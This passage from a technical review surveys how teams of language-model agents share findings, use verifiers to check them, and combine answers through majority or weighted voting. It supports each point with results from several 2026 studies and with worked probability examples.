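Asking a solver about a claim and its opposite separately can expose shared errors. A solver that accepts both "CYP3A4 breaks down most fluvastatin" and "CYP3A4 does not break down most fluvastatin" must be wrong about one of them. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, this method exposed 30 to 78 percent of the false statements that two models had both accepted in their written answers, depending on the test. It cannot detect an error when the solver accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

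Another way to catch a wrong finding is to look for evidence against an answer that everyone accepts. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had a model answer each medical question eight times. On one set, all eight answers agreed for 746 questions and were wrong for 100 of them. The model then searched for evidence against its answer and tried again. Across their tests, it abandoned wrong unanimous answers 14.0 to 26.5 percent of the time and right ones 3.3 to 5.5 percent of the time.

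A changed answer is a reason to investigate, not proof that the first answer was wrong. If the model changed 20 percent of the 100 wrong answers and 4 percent of the 646 right ones, it would change 20 wrong answers but about 26 right ones.

### Posting the data behind a conclusion

About a fifth of the errors in the ExComm study concerned points that no other solver had discussed. Comparing solvers' beliefs cannot catch these errors, but another solver may catch them if it can see the underlying data.

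In a simple example from *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), four agents each had a list of four words and together had to count how often "delta" appeared. It appeared two, one, two and zero times in the four lists, so the correct total was five.

In the first run, the second agent reported two occurrences, although its list had only one. The agents exchanged counts but not words, so none of them could catch the mistake. All four finished with a total of 18, more than the number of words they had.

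The researchers then trained the model on a different task, which rewarded it for giving its teammates correct information that helped them choose the best option. In a new run of the word count, the third agent reported zero occurrences, although it had two. In the next round, it repeated the wrong count but also posted its words: "delta, delta, beta, epsilon". The first agent read the list, changed the count to two, and got the right total. All four agents finished with the right answer.

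ExComm's method had no conflict to find until the third agent's list appeared, because no other agent had a belief about it. The third agent only had to post enough information for another agent to redo the count, even if it did not suspect a mistake.

The researchers chose this one example as an illustration, but their results on a set of similar tasks were consistent with it. Training raised the share of Qwen3-8B agents that posted all their own data from 55.3 to 65.4 percent, and the share of tasks the teams completed from 63.5 to 68.9 percent. The training changed other behavior too, so posting data may explain only part of the improvement.

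A research solver usually cannot post everything it has read, but it can post the passage that supports its claim, much as replies in Ask on Demand include exact excerpts. Checking one passage takes far less work than repeating the search that found it.

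## Why sharing works better when results can be checked

To check solver A's claim about CYP3A4, another solver has to find a source and read it carefully. In many coding and optimization tasks, a solver can check a claim by running a program. Suppose four solvers are trying to speed up a slow program, and A posts a version that it says runs in 8 seconds. B can time that version in a minute, then continue from it instead of its own version if A was right, or ignore the post if A was mistaken.

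A test or score like this is a verifier, which shows whether a result is right without relying on any agent's opinion. It catches false findings before other solvers build on them and ranks the rest, so solvers know which to use. That makes early sharing safer, though not always useful. In the experiments by Ann and colleagues, interaction often hurt teams of different models even though a program could score their solutions.

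### Passing on verified progress

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, give a simple model of the benefit. A task needs m improvements, one after another, and a verifier shows when a solver has made each one. An isolated solver has to find all m by itself. Solvers that share can all move on as soon as any of them finds the next improvement. If solver i needs time xᵢⱼ to find improvement j, the finishing times are

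$$T_{\text{isolated}} = \min_i \sum_{j=1}^{m} x_{ij} \qquad\qquad T_{\text{sharing}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i x_{ij}$$

Suppose a task needs three improvements. Agent A would take 1, 5 and 3 hours to find them, and agent B would take 4, 2 and 6 hours. Working alone, A finishes first, after 9 hours. If they share, A finds the first improvement in 1 hour, B finds the second in 2, and A finds the third in 3, so they finish after 6 hours.

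To calculate probabilities, Park and colleagues assume that a search is equally likely to succeed at every moment, however long it has lasted. If each solver needs an average of one hour per improvement, N sharing solvers need an average of m/N hours to make all m improvements. If the deadline is too short for an average solver working alone but long enough for an average sharing team, and it lengthens in proportion to m, then as m grows, the team's chance of meeting it approaches 100 percent and the chance that any isolated solver meets it approaches zero, both exponentially fast.

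The next table applies the model to four solvers with a deadline of half an hour per improvement.

| Improvements needed (m) | Sharing | Sharing, but searching like two solvers | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 91% | 59% | 71% |
| 5 | 97% | 56% | 37% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 54% | 12% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 53% | 1% |

Sharing makes no difference when a task needs only one improvement, because there is no partial progress to pass on. When a task needs ten, solvers that share their progress almost always finish in time. An isolated solver rarely does, because it would have to work at twice its usual speed throughout.

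The third column shows the effect of herding. Park and colleagues model herding by treating N solvers as only g independent groups, with all members of a group making the same moves. In the table, g is 2. Herding makes sharing worse than isolation when the task needs one or two improvements, but not when it needs five or more. If all four solvers made the same moves, g would be 1, and they would have only a 3 percent chance of finishing a task that needs ten improvements in time, which is lower than the chance for isolated solvers.

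The model contains no false findings, because the verifier catches them all. It also leaves out any work a solver would need to do to use another's improvement.

### Results with good and poor tests

Park and colleagues tested teams whose agents could share from the start through a common directory. Instead of a private phase, the agents had instructions meant to keep their approaches different. Each agent first had to declare an approach that no teammate had claimed. It could adopt a teammate's approach if that approach scored clearly better or its own was stuck, but it still had to keep one real difference.

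One test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games without instructions. Agents can see when they complete a level, so they know which discoveries work. Newer models solve the games easily, so the researchers used an older one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Teams of five completed 8.0 percent of the games, compared with 2.2 percent for five isolated agents when a success by any one of them counted. Matching the team would have taken 33 isolated agents and 4.9 times as many tokens. The gain came from only a few of the 25 games. In one, isolated agents failed all 64 attempts, while teams of five succeeded in 65 percent of theirs.

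In another test, agents wrote a program to fit irregular puzzle pieces into the smallest possible box. One agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible, but its own version was slow and barely raised the score. A teammate rebuilt the idea from the first agent's message alone and made it fast. A third agent extended it to count contact with the walls of the box. Their program scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 isolated runs. Nobody could have told from the score that the idea was good until the second agent had a fast version.

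Sharing put the teams at a disadvantage early in several of the tests, but they later overtook the isolated agents. When the researchers gave each agent in a team of five only a fifth of the usual number of moves, the team did worse than one agent with the same total number of moves. The teams' instructions also told agents to keep working until time ran out and to change methods after three attempts without progress. Those instructions could help an isolated agent too, so some of the gain may not come from sharing.

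The result was different on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. A single agent succeeded 52.5 percent of the time and a team of two succeeded 60.7 percent of the time, while at least one of two isolated agents succeeded 62.4 percent of the time. The gap between the team and the isolated pair amounts to only one or two tasks. The comparison also favors isolation, because the isolated pair gets credit if either agent succeeds, while the team has to submit one shared result.

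Park and colleagues suggest that weak tests may partly explain this. The official test runs only after the agents finish, and the checks they can run earlier may cover only part of the task. In one task, agents had to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue, but the available check did not confirm that the eigenvalue was the largest. In another, they had to produce a working mailing list, but the check covered subscribing and not unsubscribing or delivering announcements. An agent could therefore post a wrong result that had passed every available check. If only the finished solution can be verified, m is effectively 1, as in the first row of the table, where sharing cannot help and herding does harm.

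### Several small teams instead of one large one

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested larger groups on 12 tasks, such as speeding up programs for graphics processors and completing mathematical proofs. Agents built on Qwen3.8-27B usually worked for 12 hours and could post to a shared forum at any time. The forum software labelled every post with the posting agent's best score so far, which gave other agents some idea of whose results to build on.

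On a task of sorting the points of a network into categories, a single agent scored 52.1 on average, the best of ten isolated agents scored 69.1, and a team of ten scored 79.0. Teams of ten beat the best of ten isolated agents on eight of the 12 tasks. One of the four exceptions was a programming task on which almost every attempt scored zero, so the agents had little progress to share.

On two of the 12 tasks, agents could test their own work but could not call an official scorer during the run. On one, the average team scored 0.643 and the best of ten isolated agents scored 0.720. On the other, the average team scored 0.530 and the best isolated agent scored 0.520. Two tasks are too few to show that the missing scorer mattered, but the results fit the idea that sharing helps most when agents can measure their progress.

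The researchers ran teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks, and the average score fell on all four when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. The best result from ten separate teams of ten beat the result from one team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone.

Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to copying. In one run with nine agents, six resubmitted a teammate's new best solution within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. A verifier does not prevent this, because it shows every agent the same best solution to copy. But the researchers ran very large teams only once or twice on each task. The forum's index also showed agents in those teams only unread posts and the newest 100 titles, so a crowded forum may explain part of the decline.

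Several small teams also have several chances to do unusually well. If attempts have an average score of μ and a standard deviation of σ, and the scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of n attempts is

$$\mu + a_n\sigma$$

where aₙ is about 1.54 for 10 attempts and 2.51 for 100. On the network task, σ was 11.8 for single agents and 8.5 for teams of ten. The formula predicts 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8, or about 82, for the best of 100 isolated agents, and 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5, or about 92, for the best of ten teams. The measured values were 81.5 and 95.1. A single team of 100 counts as one attempt, so its expected score is just its average.

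Keeping teams separate protects diversity in roughly the way a private phase does, but the separation lasts for the whole run. This approach also depends on a verifier to pick the best team at the end.

With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams had a clear advantage on only three of the eight tasks. The model already did well alone on several of the others, which left little for teammates to add.

### Four agents training one model

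*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer project in which four Claude Opus 5.5 agents had 104 hours to turn Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model with only basic training, into a capable assistant. Each agent had its own machine with eight graphics processors. A fixed set of six tests, run outside the agents' control, scored any version of the model on request. The agents raised the score from 15.9 to 67.3, about level with the 66.5 of the assistant the model's developer had released.

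For the first 15.8 hours, the agents read one another's files but did not exchange models. Then the operator told them that the team's submission would count for the final result. An agent fetched a teammate's model 56 seconds later, and the team made 57 such transfers in all. From hour 21 on, every new best model combined training by several agents. Sharing models was much safer than sharing unchecked findings, because an agent could use test scores to check whether a combined model was better before building on it.

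The delay resembled a private phase, but the researchers had not planned it as one and ran the project only once, so they cannot say whether it helped. It produced little diversity, since all four agents had chosen the same public dataset as their main source of training examples within the first hour. Like the agents that built the same feature of libexpat, these copies of one model made the same choice independently.

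Even good tests can mislead agents slightly. When the agents retested 23 of their best models, 19 had scored higher the first time than their average on the retests, because picking the highest scores partly means picking lucky ones.

The tests also scored only the models, not the data used to train them. The agents fixed many problems with the format and length of training examples but rarely checked whether the answers in them were correct. One agent noticed that some answers looked "like noise" and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it.

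### A shared log of facts and failures

In DELM, the programming system that Mao and colleagues built, agents work at their own pace, with no private phase or rounds. Each agent posts a result as soon as another agent could use it. Before starting a piece of work, an agent claims it in a shared queue so the others can see who is doing what. Each agent still submits its own complete solution.

Agents can add entries to DELM's shared log but cannot change or delete them. FACT entries record findings that an agent's observations support, and FAIL entries record approaches or hypotheses that observations contradicted. Both kinds include the conditions under which they apply and the supporting evidence, and agents can attach files for others to inspect or copy.

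To correct a mistake, an agent adds a FAIL entry describing when the problem occurs, and the fix follows as another entry. The failure stays open until an agent deals with it. Before submitting, every agent must read the log and resolve any failure that affects its solution. A correction can therefore reach agents that have already used the faulty result, as long as someone notices the fault.

In one task, a Python library left out the comma that belongs in a tuple with one element, such as (1,). The code that prints tuples seemed the most likely cause. One agent changed that code, saw no difference in the output, and posted this result. Another agent read the post and found the fault in a different file. The first agent's post was useful because it reported what happened when the library was run, rather than an opinion about the cause.

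Mao and colleagues tested DELM on ten tasks from each of two coding benchmarks, choosing tasks that took a single agent a long time. The single-agent rows show results for OpenAI's Codex tool with GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5. The DELM figures are averages over every agent's submission.

| Arrangement | Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5.5 | DeepSWE v1.1, GPT-6 Astra | DeepSWE v1.1, Opus 5.5 |
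|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 71.7% | 81.7% | 88.3% | 71.7% |
| Manager with subordinates | 71.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| DELM, two agents | 85.0% | 93.3% | 98.3% | 88.3% |
| DELM, four agents | 81.7% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 90.8% |

DELM with two agents beat a single agent by 10 to 17 points, but Mao and colleagues did not compare it with the better of two isolated runs. In the Terminal-Bench test by Park and colleagues, teams also beat a single agent but did not beat the better of two isolated runs, so the two results do not conflict.

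On Terminal-Bench, going from two DELM agents to four lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Mao and colleagues attribute the drop to each of the four agents building less of its own solution and taking more from the others. Parts are then more likely to fit together badly, and a defect in one shared part can end up in several submissions. This explanation is plausible, but the drops are too small to confirm it, at about 1.2 standard errors with Opus 5.5 and about a third of one with GPT-6 Astra.

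Adding agents reduced accuracy in some cases but improved it in others. Four agents did better than two on DeepSWE with Opus 5.5 and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. They also did much better on two tasks that required rebuilding a large program in two hours. On one of these tasks, the rebuilt program passed 34 percent of the tests with a single agent, 41 percent with two DELM agents and 53 percent with four.

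Mao and colleagues also tested a version in which agents could post only after finishing a whole piece of work. With early posting, two agents were 1.5 times as fast as one when using GPT-6 Astra and 2.0 times as fast when using Opus 5.5. Without it, they were slightly slower than one agent. Accuracy fell by no more than about 3 points, so sharing early mainly saved time in this system.

### What changes when there is no test

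With a reliable test, the main drawback of a private phase is also lost time. Suppose the four solvers in the earlier example, who need ten improvements in five hours, work alone for the first half of that time and then all continue from the best version. Under the same model, they have a 92 percent chance of finishing in time, compared with 99.5 percent if they share throughout and 12 percent if they never share. If the solvers would herd into two groups without the private phase, their chance would fall to 54 percent, so even a private phase this long would be worthwhile.

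An open research question often has no such test. C can look for a better source than A's review, but it has to interpret that source too and may make the same mistake.

Suppose four solvers vote on the answer to a question that takes five steps of reasoning. Each solver gets each step right 90 percent of the time, and nobody can test a step. A chain of five steps is then right 59 percent of the time. If the solvers accept one another's steps without question, they build a single chain, so the vote is also right 59 percent of the time. If they work independently and their wrong answers all differ, the right answer wins the vote outright about 81 percent of the time. Real solvers fall between these extremes, since they can sometimes correct one another and often make the same mistakes.

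Running code does not always test whether its result is correct. On BixBench, an analysis can run without errors and still include the wrong samples, much as a wrong Terminal-Bench solution can pass incomplete checks. This may help explain why Mutual-Evolve without a private phase did no better on BixBench than a single agent.

Sharing can still help without a test. Mao and colleagues tried DELM on 125 questions about sets of long documents, where agents had no score to consult. With four models, it beat the best alternative by 3.6 to 5.7 points. These agents could divide up the reading and already had the documents containing the evidence, whereas a research agent also has to find its sources and decide whether they apply. The alternatives did not include a vote among isolated solvers, so the comparison does not show whether sharing was better than making several separate attempts.

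The need for a private phase may therefore depend on the finding as well as the question. Solvers could post a calculation with its code in round 1, because any of them can rerun it, but keep a conclusion about the enzyme private until they have looked up the patient's drug. In the earlier timing model, waiting gains nothing if first findings are 90 percent right, and findings that have passed a good test may well reach that level. None of these studies tested releasing different kinds of findings at different times. Even a correct calculation could draw every solver toward the same lead, so checking removes only one of the two reasons for a private phase.

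## Combining the answers by weighted voting

When a task has a reliable test, a program can score every solver's answer and keep the best one. Without such a test, most systems choose an answer by counting votes.

### Why a majority can beat its members

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than a single voter. Suppose that several solvers choose between two options, that each is right with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. With three solvers, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has the probability

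$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If three independent voters are each right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65 percent of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) summarizes the general result for independent voters. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy rises toward certainty if each voter is better than chance and falls toward zero if each is worse.

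| Number of solvers | Majority is right if p = 0.6 | Majority is right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

An even number of solvers can also tie. Four solvers that are each right 60 percent of the time split two against two on 35 percent of questions. If a coin toss settles the ties, the group is right 65 percent of the time, as often as three solvers. The fourth solver therefore doesn't improve accuracy unless the tie-breaking rule uses more information. A rule that picked the right side of a tie 60 percent of the time would raise accuracy to 68 percent, as much as a fifth solver would.

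### Weighting votes by the number of posts

Mutual-Evolve counts votes after the solvers' final confirmation of their answers. The vote of solver i has the weight

$$w_i = 1 + \beta H_i$$

where Hᵢ is the number of entries the solver wrote to the workspace and β is 0.1. A solver that posted nothing has a weight of 1, and a solver that posted ten entries has a weight of 2. The program adds up the weights behind each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Wu and colleagues chose this rule to give more influence to solvers whose findings entered the shared record.

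With β this small, the weights rarely overturn a majority. If solver C stands alone against A, B and D, it wins only if

$$1 + 0.1H_C > 3 + 0.1(H_A + H_B + H_D)$$

which means that C must have written over 20 more entries than the other three together. The next table gives the condition for every way that four votes can fall.

| Votes | When the number of entries affects the result |
|---|---|
| 4 | Never |
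| 3 to 1 | The lone solver wins if it wrote over 20 more entries than the other three together |
| 2 to 1 to 1 | The pair loses if one of the others wrote over 10 more entries than the pair together |
| 2 to 2 | The pair with more entries wins |
| 1 to 1 to 1 to 1 | The solver with the most entries wins |

In the fluvastatin run described earlier, C posted two entries, A and D posted one each, and B posted none. If B and D had voted with A for CYP3A4, the totals would have been 3.2 for CYP3A4 and 1.2 for C's answer. To win, C would have needed 23 entries, or nearly five per round from the start of sharing to the round in which it stopped.

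If D alone had voted with A, the agents would have split two to two, with two entries on each side and a total of 2.2 for each answer. The program breaks an exact tie in favor of the answer that comes first in its list of responses, so the system would answer CYP3A4 if the list started with A. One more post from C, on any subject, would have changed the answer to CYP2C9.

Wu and colleagues also tested Mutual-Evolve with equal weights. On HLE-Gold, the weighted version scored 41.6 percent and the equal-weight version 40.9 percent, a difference of one question. On BixBench, the scores were 42.4 and 40.4 percent, a difference of about four questions. If the two versions were run separately, chance alone would typically produce a larger gap than five questions out of 354. If Wu and colleagues instead recounted the same answers under both rules, the weights did produce a net gain in those runs,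 but that gain depends on a handful of close votes.

Giving more weight to solvers that post more entries might help if those solvers have also found more evidence. But a wrong entry adds as much weight as a right one, and a solver can gain extra weight by splitting one finding into three entries. The rule also favors slow solvers, since one that stops in round 11 has only one round to post in, while one still working in round 20 has had ten.

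A solver also keeps its weight when it changes its answer. If A posts five entries in support of CYP3A4 and then switches to CYP2C9 during the final confirmation, those five entries add 0.5 to the total for CYP2C9.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

A better-founded weight would depend on how often each solver is right. The best such weight follows from probability theory when there are two options, X and Y, that seem equally likely before the vote. If a solver is right with probability p, a vote for X is p/(1 − p) times as likely when X is the right answer as when Y is. If the solvers are independent, these ratios multiply, so the odds in favor of X are

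$$\frac{P(X)}{P(Y)} = \prod_{i \text{ votes } X} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \times \prod_{j \text{ votes } Y} \frac{1-p_j}{p_j}$$

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. X is then more likely than Y if its voters have the larger total weight, where each weight is

$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

This quantity, called the log-odds, is 0.41 for a solver that is right 60 percent of the time and 1.39 for one that is right 80 percent of the time. A solver that is right half the time has a weight of zero, because its vote carries no information.

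The 80 percent solver therefore outweighs three 60 percent solvers (total weight 1.22) but not four (1.62). If it disagrees with three of them, it is right 54 percent of the time. In a group of one 80 percent solver and three 60 percent solvers, an ordinary vote with random tie-breaking is right 72 percent of the time, and a weighted vote is right 80 percent of the time because it always follows the best solver. A Mutual-Evolve solver would need about 24 entries to gain the same advantage over a solver with none.

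Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that no other way of combining the answers is more accurate under these assumptions. They also extend the rule to questions with L options, for which the weight is

$$w_i = \ln\frac{(L-1)\,p_i}{1-p_i}$$

With four options, the weights become 1.50 and 2.48, so two 60 percent solvers that agree now outweigh one 80 percent solver. When there are several wrong options, independent solvers seldom pick the same wrong one by accident, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

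If all the solvers are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the best rule is an ordinary vote. This is roughly true of four copies of one model that use the same tools, although their different temperatures may make some copies better than others. Unequal weights make sense for such copies only if there is evidence that a particular run went better than the rest. C's page on fluvastatin is evidence of this kind, and much stronger evidence than the number of entries C posted.

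Developers rarely know how accurate each solver is on new questions, so Ai and colleagues estimated accuracy without an answer key, from how often the models agreed with one another over a whole set of questions. They combined the answers of GPT-4o and three smaller models on three question sets. In UltraFeedback, the models choose which of two responses people would prefer. In MMLU, they answer four-option exam questions, and in ARMMAN, they predict which women will stop using a maternal health service.

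| Question set | Ordinary vote | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

Weighting improved on the ordinary vote each time, but by no more than 1.5 points. It helped more on the MMLU questions for which at least two models chose the same wrong option, raising accuracy from 17.2 to 24.8 percent. Adding four weaker models lowered the weighted score on MMLU to between 88.5 and 88.6 percent, so their low weights did not fully offset their errors.

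A simulation by Ai and colleagues shows why the gain over the best solver tends to be small. It used four independent solvers that were right 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time. On questions with two options, the best solver's weight is 2.20 and the others' weights add up to 2.64, so the others can overrule it only if all three agree against it. This corrects a wrong answer on 3.4 percent of questions but replaces a right one on 2.2 percent, for a net gain of about one percentage point. In the simulation, the best solver scored 90.3 percent, the weighted vote 91.4 percent and the ordinary vote 85.1 percent.

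If two models make the same mistakes, they agree often, so estimating accuracy from agreement can make both look more accurate than they are. The method also needs many similar questions with a fixed list of options. Ai and colleagues leave open how to set the weights for open-ended questions, which are the kind a research agent usually gets.

### How shared mistakes reduce the number of votes

Condorcet's result depends on independence, which solvers lose when they read one another's work. If r is again the correlation between two solvers' mistakes, the share of right votes among N solvers varies by chance as much as it would among a smaller number of independent solvers:

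$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

The effective number of votes, a measure from survey sampling, is the number of independent votes that would be as informative as a group of correlated ones. For n solvers with a correlation of r between each pair of votes, it is n/(1 + (n − 1)r). Four solvers with a correlation of 0.3 therefore have 4/1.9, or about 2.1 effective votes. Eight have about 2.6, and adding more solvers can't raise the number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If sharing findings raised the correlation to 0.8, four solvers would have only about 1.2 effective votes.

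Sharing can make solvers more accurate as well as more alike, so a low number does not prove that sharing did harm. If all four solvers read C's page and answer CYP2C9, their answers are correct even though together they may amount to little more than one vote.

Kohli measured the effective number of votes for nine models from seven families, none of which saw the others' answers. In the main test, the models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted the most common answer among 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.391, so the nine models had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

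The next table shows the results of this test and three others. For the weighted vote, Kohli used the correct answers to some of the questions to estimate each model's accuracy. The last column is a prediction of how well the nine would do if they made the same kinds of mistakes independently.

| Task | Ordinary vote | Weighted vote | Best single model | Independent models (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
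| Comparing sentences, first set | 72.0% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Comparing sentences, second set | 77.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better response | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Weighting by accuracy closed almost none of the gap between the ordinary vote and the prediction for independent models. The models in the first test had error rates between 28 and 36 percent, so their weights could not differ much. A method that estimated each model's typical errors from the pattern of votes did best among the reliable methods, but it closed only 11 percent of the gap on one task and did worse than an ordinary vote on another. A third method, which accounted for the correlations, closed 21 percent of the gap on one task but also did worse than the ordinary vote on another.

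No set of positive weights can correct a mistake that every voter makes. In the first test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with more than 99.9 percent if the models had been independent.

Some of these mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, on which people also disagreed. But the nine models had only 2.67 effective votes even on the pairs where at least 80 percent of people gave the same answer. Using models from different companies did not solve the problem, since the three most correlated pairs of models were each from two different companies. The models had no tools, though, so research agents that find different sources might make less similar mistakes.

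### How seeing a wrong answer can reverse a vote

The effective number of votes shows how much a group's result depends on chance, but not whether the group leans toward the right answer. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, measure this with the truth margin, which is the expected share of votes for the right answer minus the share for the most popular wrong one:

$$\Delta = p - c\,(1-p)$$

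Here p is the solvers' average chance of being right, and c is the fraction of wrong votes that go to the most popular wrong answer. The model in the earlier example is right 30 percent of the time. Its margin is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 if its errors spread evenly over seven wrong answers, and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 if they all fall on one.

Adding independent solvers therefore helps the right answer only if the margin is positive. Running the same model more times does not change p or c, so it cannot turn a negative margin into a positive one. Shen and Yao drew 20 answers per question from several models. On many of the questions where the vote failed, all the wrong answers were identical.

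Now suppose that every solver sees the same wrong answer before voting, adopts it with probability b, and otherwise votes as it would have done. The margin over that wrong answer becomes

$$\Delta' = (1-b)\,\Delta - b$$

which is negative whenever b is greater than Δ/(1 + Δ). A margin of 0.2 reverses if b is above 0.17. If b is 0.26, as in one set of runs by Xie and colleagues, a margin of 0.2 falls to −0.11, and any margin below 0.35 reverses. If the answer the solvers see is right, the same tendency to copy raises the margin from 0.2 to 0.41.

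These effects cancel out on average if the answer comes from a solver of the same ability as the voters. The vote still becomes less reliable, because all the solvers lean toward the same answer on each question. For example, if 25 solvers are each right 60 percent of the time on questions with two options and they answer independently, their vote is right 85 percent of the time. If they all first see the answer of another such solver and each adopts it with probability 0.26, each is still right 60 percent of the time, but their vote is right only about 70 percent of the time.

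This calculation assumes that solvers copy right and wrong answers equally often. Sharing can improve the vote if they copy right answers more often, which is more likely when each answer comes with evidence they can check.

### A blind panel compared with agents that exchange answers

Shen and Yao used these ideas to design a system that consults other models only when one model seems unsure. A small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, reasons about a question, and the program records the model's leading answer partway through if the model's confidence is high enough at that point. If this differs from the final answer, three other models solve the question without seeing either answer or one another's work. The program then picks whichever of the two answers gets more of their votes, or a third answer if at least two of the three models agree on it. The program consulted these models on about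 17 percent of questions.

For comparison, the same four models all answered every question, read one another's responses, revised their answers once and voted. With Qwen3-4B, the blind panel averaged 73.8 percent over seven sets of questions and the exchange averaged 72.6 percent. With Qwen3-8B, the scores were 75.0 and 74.0 percent. The blind panel also used about 30 percent fewer tokens.

Most of the advantage came from MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The panel led by 4.7 and 6.0 points on that set. Without it, the panel's average lead was 0.7 points with Qwen3-4B and 0.1 points with Qwen3-8B. The two systems also differed in when they consulted the other models and how they counted votes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing other answers. It does show that a panel can do about as well without exchanging answers, while using fewer resources.

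One question shows how an exchange can go wrong. It was a puzzle about lowering three members of a royal family from a tower with a rope, two baskets and a cannonball. At first, two agents chose the right answer and two chose the same wrong one. After reading one another's work, both agents that had been right switched to the wrong answer and one that had been wrong switched to the right one, so the wrong answer won three votes to one. When the other three models worked as a blind panel, two chose the right answer and it won.

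When Shen and Yao replaced the panel's members with three more copies of Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the MuSiQue questions that went to the panel fell from 55 to 25 percent. This fits the idea that copies of one model repeat its mistakes, but some of the original panel's models may have been better at these questions. Adding two more models to the original panel did not improve results on any of the three sets tested.

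### Auditing the points where reasoning diverges

A program can also look at the reasoning behind the answers instead of counting them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, describe a system that works as follows:

1. It splits each agent's written solution into short steps.
2. It merges steps that have nearly the same meaning, starting from the beginning of each solution. The result is a tree that branches wherever the agents' reasoning diverges.
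3. At each branching point, a language model called the auditor reads the steps the agents shared and the first few steps of each branch, then picks the branch with the better support.
4. The system follows that branch to the next branching point, and so on until it reaches an answer. It can also keep several branches open in case an early choice was wrong.

For the fluvastatin question, the solvers might agree that fluconazole blocks both enzymes and then diverge. A's branch continues with "Statins depend on CYP3A4", and C's with "CYP2C9 breaks down most fluvastatin". An auditor that compares only these two steps, rather than two long records, could notice that A assumes fluvastatin behaves like other statins. It can then favor C's branch even if three solvers took A's.

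Language models may still prefer the more popular branch. To keep the auditor from relying on popularity, Yang and colleagues trained it on pairs of right and wrong branches in which the right one did not always have more support.

They tested the method with four existing multi-agent systems on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of exam questions. On average, it beat majority voting by about 3.2 percentage points. The next table splits questions from two of the mathematics sets, GSM8K and the harder AMC, by whether the majority was right.

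| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, only a minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, only a minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A model judges the complete solutions | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| Audit of branching points | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

The audit recovered most of the correct answers that a majority vote would have lost, but it also overturned some majorities that were correct. On GSM8K, it does better than voting if there is at least one question with a correct minority for every 24 with a correct majority. On AMC, it needs about one for every ten. The audit used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for judging complete solutions.

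The agents used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the stronger models benefited less. With the strongest, Qwen2.5-7B, majority voting already scored 92 to 94 percent on GSM8K, and the audit added only 0.4 to 0.7 points. Yang and colleagues also note that the method can help little if no agent found the right answer or if all the agents reasoned alike. When an early finding is wrong, sharing from the start makes both situations more likely.

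Research questions add another difficulty because the auditor reads only what the agents wrote. It can catch a false assumption or an arithmetic mistake, but if C and A each cite a source that seems to support their claim, someone has to open the sources. Yang and colleagues list checking with tools as future work, though ExComm already does this during the search.

### Choosing by stated confidence

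Some tasks have no short answer to vote on. The result of an AppWorld task, for example, is a set of changes in simulated apps. *Ask on Demand*, whose agents request information from one another, therefore has every agent state its confidence at the end and selects the most confident agent's result. The paper also uses the benchmark's official check to measure how often at least one agent completed the task, which is the score a perfect selection method would reach.

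| Number of agents | Isolated, selected result | Isolated, best available | *Ask on Demand*, selected result | *Ask on Demand*, best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53.9% | 67.2% | 62.8% | 73.6% |
| 5 | 49.2% | 69.2% | 57.5% | 79.2% |
| 7 | 52.5% | 80.8% | 64.2% | 82.5% |
| 9 | 55.8% | 88.3% | 62.5% | 89.2% |

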